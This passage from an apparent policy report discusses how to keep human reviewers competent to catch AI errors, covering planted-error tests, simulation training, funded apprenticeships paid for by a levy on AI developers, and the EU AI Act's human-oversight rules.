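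The test also needs to include sound work, to measure false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), another test of AI reviewers, used one clean copy of each paper and three copies with planted errors, only a few in each so that they resembled ordinary papers. The planted errors may still differ from those that researchers make naturally.

A small test measures skill only roughly. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases would estimate the lawyer's d′ of 1.645, a measure of how well the lawyer tells flawed cases from sound ones, with a standard error of about 0.25. If the lawyer catches 50% of the errors in the test, the true rate could plausibly be between about 31% and 69%. Raising the number of sound cases to 400 narrows the range to about 38% to 62%.

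At 15 minutes a memo, the smaller test would take one lawyer 50 hours. A firm could instead divide the 200 memos among ten lawyers, at five hours each. That would measure the group's skill but show little about any one lawyer's. It might be enough for a yearly check, but it would not detect a small loss of skill from one year to the next.

People may look harder for errors when they know they are being tested. Mitchell and colleagues recommend monitoring how well oversight works during actual use. An employer could do this by mixing planted errors into the normal workload. The employer would need a reliable way to remove any that reviewers missed, so that no client received a memo with a false deadline.

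The same tests can show that the checker has deteriorated. If it catches fewer errors in new cases than it did a year ago, the work may have changed in ways the checker can't handle. Detecting this decline matters because Gan and Gan's reserve calculation applies only once the organization knows the checker has failed.

Planted-error tests directly measure whether reviewers catch mistakes, and an employer could start using them now. The tests can't supply missing experts, but they can teach reviewers if someone explains each error the reviewers missed.

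### Simulation

Simulation can provide practice that ordinary work no longer does. In a 2011 review that Gan and Gan cite, medical trainees who practiced deliberately on simulations did better at specific skills than those with traditional clinical training. The review doesn't show that simulation can replace years of seeing patients. Gan and Gan point out that, for each task, someone has to check whether the exercises cover the range of cases people meet at work.

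Nuclear plants can build realistic simulators because engineers understand how a reactor responds. US federal regulations (eCFR) require the simulators used in operator tests to show how the plant would respond in normal operation and in accidents. A law firm has no comparable model of how a judge or a bankrupt tenant will behave.

A law firm can train people on old cases whose outcomes it knows. A trainee could review a lease that later led to a lawsuit, write down the risks, and then read what the court decided. The only significant expense would be the trainee's and supervisor's time. AI-generated cases would be even cheaper, but they might leave out exactly the problems that AI fails to recognize.

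Catalini and colleagues want governments to widen access to simulated practice, which would help people whose employers won't pay for it. Simulation is most clearly worth the money for rare emergencies, since even a busy professional may go years without seeing one.

### Paying for new experts

Practice requirements and tests for current staff don't help people firms never hire. A paid apprenticeship could have beginners draft some documents without AI, compare their drafts with an AI model's, and look for planted errors in both. This would restore some of the practice that disappeared with junior jobs and teach apprentices to evaluate AI.

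The obstacle is money. The law firm in the earlier example loses $30,000 on each associate once AI does most of the routine work, so it would need a subsidy of about that much per associate to break even.

The firm might earn some of this by selling apprentices' critiques of AI answers to developers, after a partner reviewed them. At Mercor's average rate of $86 an hour, an apprentice would cover the loss in about 350 hours, or roughly a sixth of a working year. But beginners would probably earn less, and the partner's time costs money too. The critiques could also help automate the work the apprentice hopes to do.

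A levy on AI developers could pay for the subsidy instead. Mercor pays its contractors about $4 million a day, or $1.46 billion a year. A 10% levy on those payments would raise $146 million from Mercor's clients, enough to cover a $30,000 loss on each of about 4,900 apprentices. If firms would have hired half of them anyway, the levy would create only about 2,400 new places.

The choice of what to tax matters as much as the rate. A levy on payments to experts would encourage developers to switch to AI-written rubrics or records from ordinary workplaces, and it would raise less money as they switched. A levy on sales of AI services would be harder to avoid and would also cover models that learned the work without paid experts, which is fairer if AI use in general is what removes beginners' tasks.

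The case for levies and subsidized apprenticeships rests on economic reasoning rather than trials with AI. Governments could test the idea by offering the subsidy to randomly chosen firms, then comparing how many beginners the firms with and without it hired and how well those beginners found errors unaided three years later.

Experts who bargain collectively could have more influence over how developers use their knowledge than any of them has alone. A union could demand that developers put part of each payment into a training fund, or that experts be free to report dangerous patterns they find in a model's answers.

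American labor law protects collective bargaining by employees but not by independent contractors, so protection for Mercor's contractors may depend largely on the lawsuits over whether they are really employees. Bargaining over commissioned work would also not cover public text or workplace records.

Past agreements are weak evidence that bargaining preserves skill. Le Monde's journalists and the metalworkers' unions won agreements that improved members' incomes or security, but a lawyer with a guaranteed job who only approves AI drafts could still lose the ability to find what is missing from them.

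### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act has rules on who may oversee high-risk AI, but they do not yet apply. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must let overseers understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

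The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give those people the support they need.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, they will apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

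Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A private clinic could keep using an older model of colonoscopy software without meeting the new oversight rules. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same. A law firm's drafting tool would probably not count as high-risk.

The same regulation weakened a broader duty to teach staff about AI. Organizations used to have to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

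*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* criticizes the Act for requiring a human overseer without specifying how competent that person must be. This overlooks Article 26, which addresses competence. But as Gan and Gan point out, the Act doesn't set out how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they could manage if part of the system failed. It sets no minimum amount of unaided practice and no test of how many errors an overseer can find.

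Suppose a hospital's radiologists qualified in 2025 and have read every scan with AI since 2028. It is unclear what the hospital would have to show in 2035 to prove that they still had the necessary competence.

The European Commission could settle some of this without a new law, because the amended Act provides for guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26. The guidelines could recommend testing the radiologists every year, without the AI, on scans with known diagnoses, and counting their false alarms. Those who failed could read scans under supervision until they passed, much as reactor operators work under supervision after too long away from the controls.
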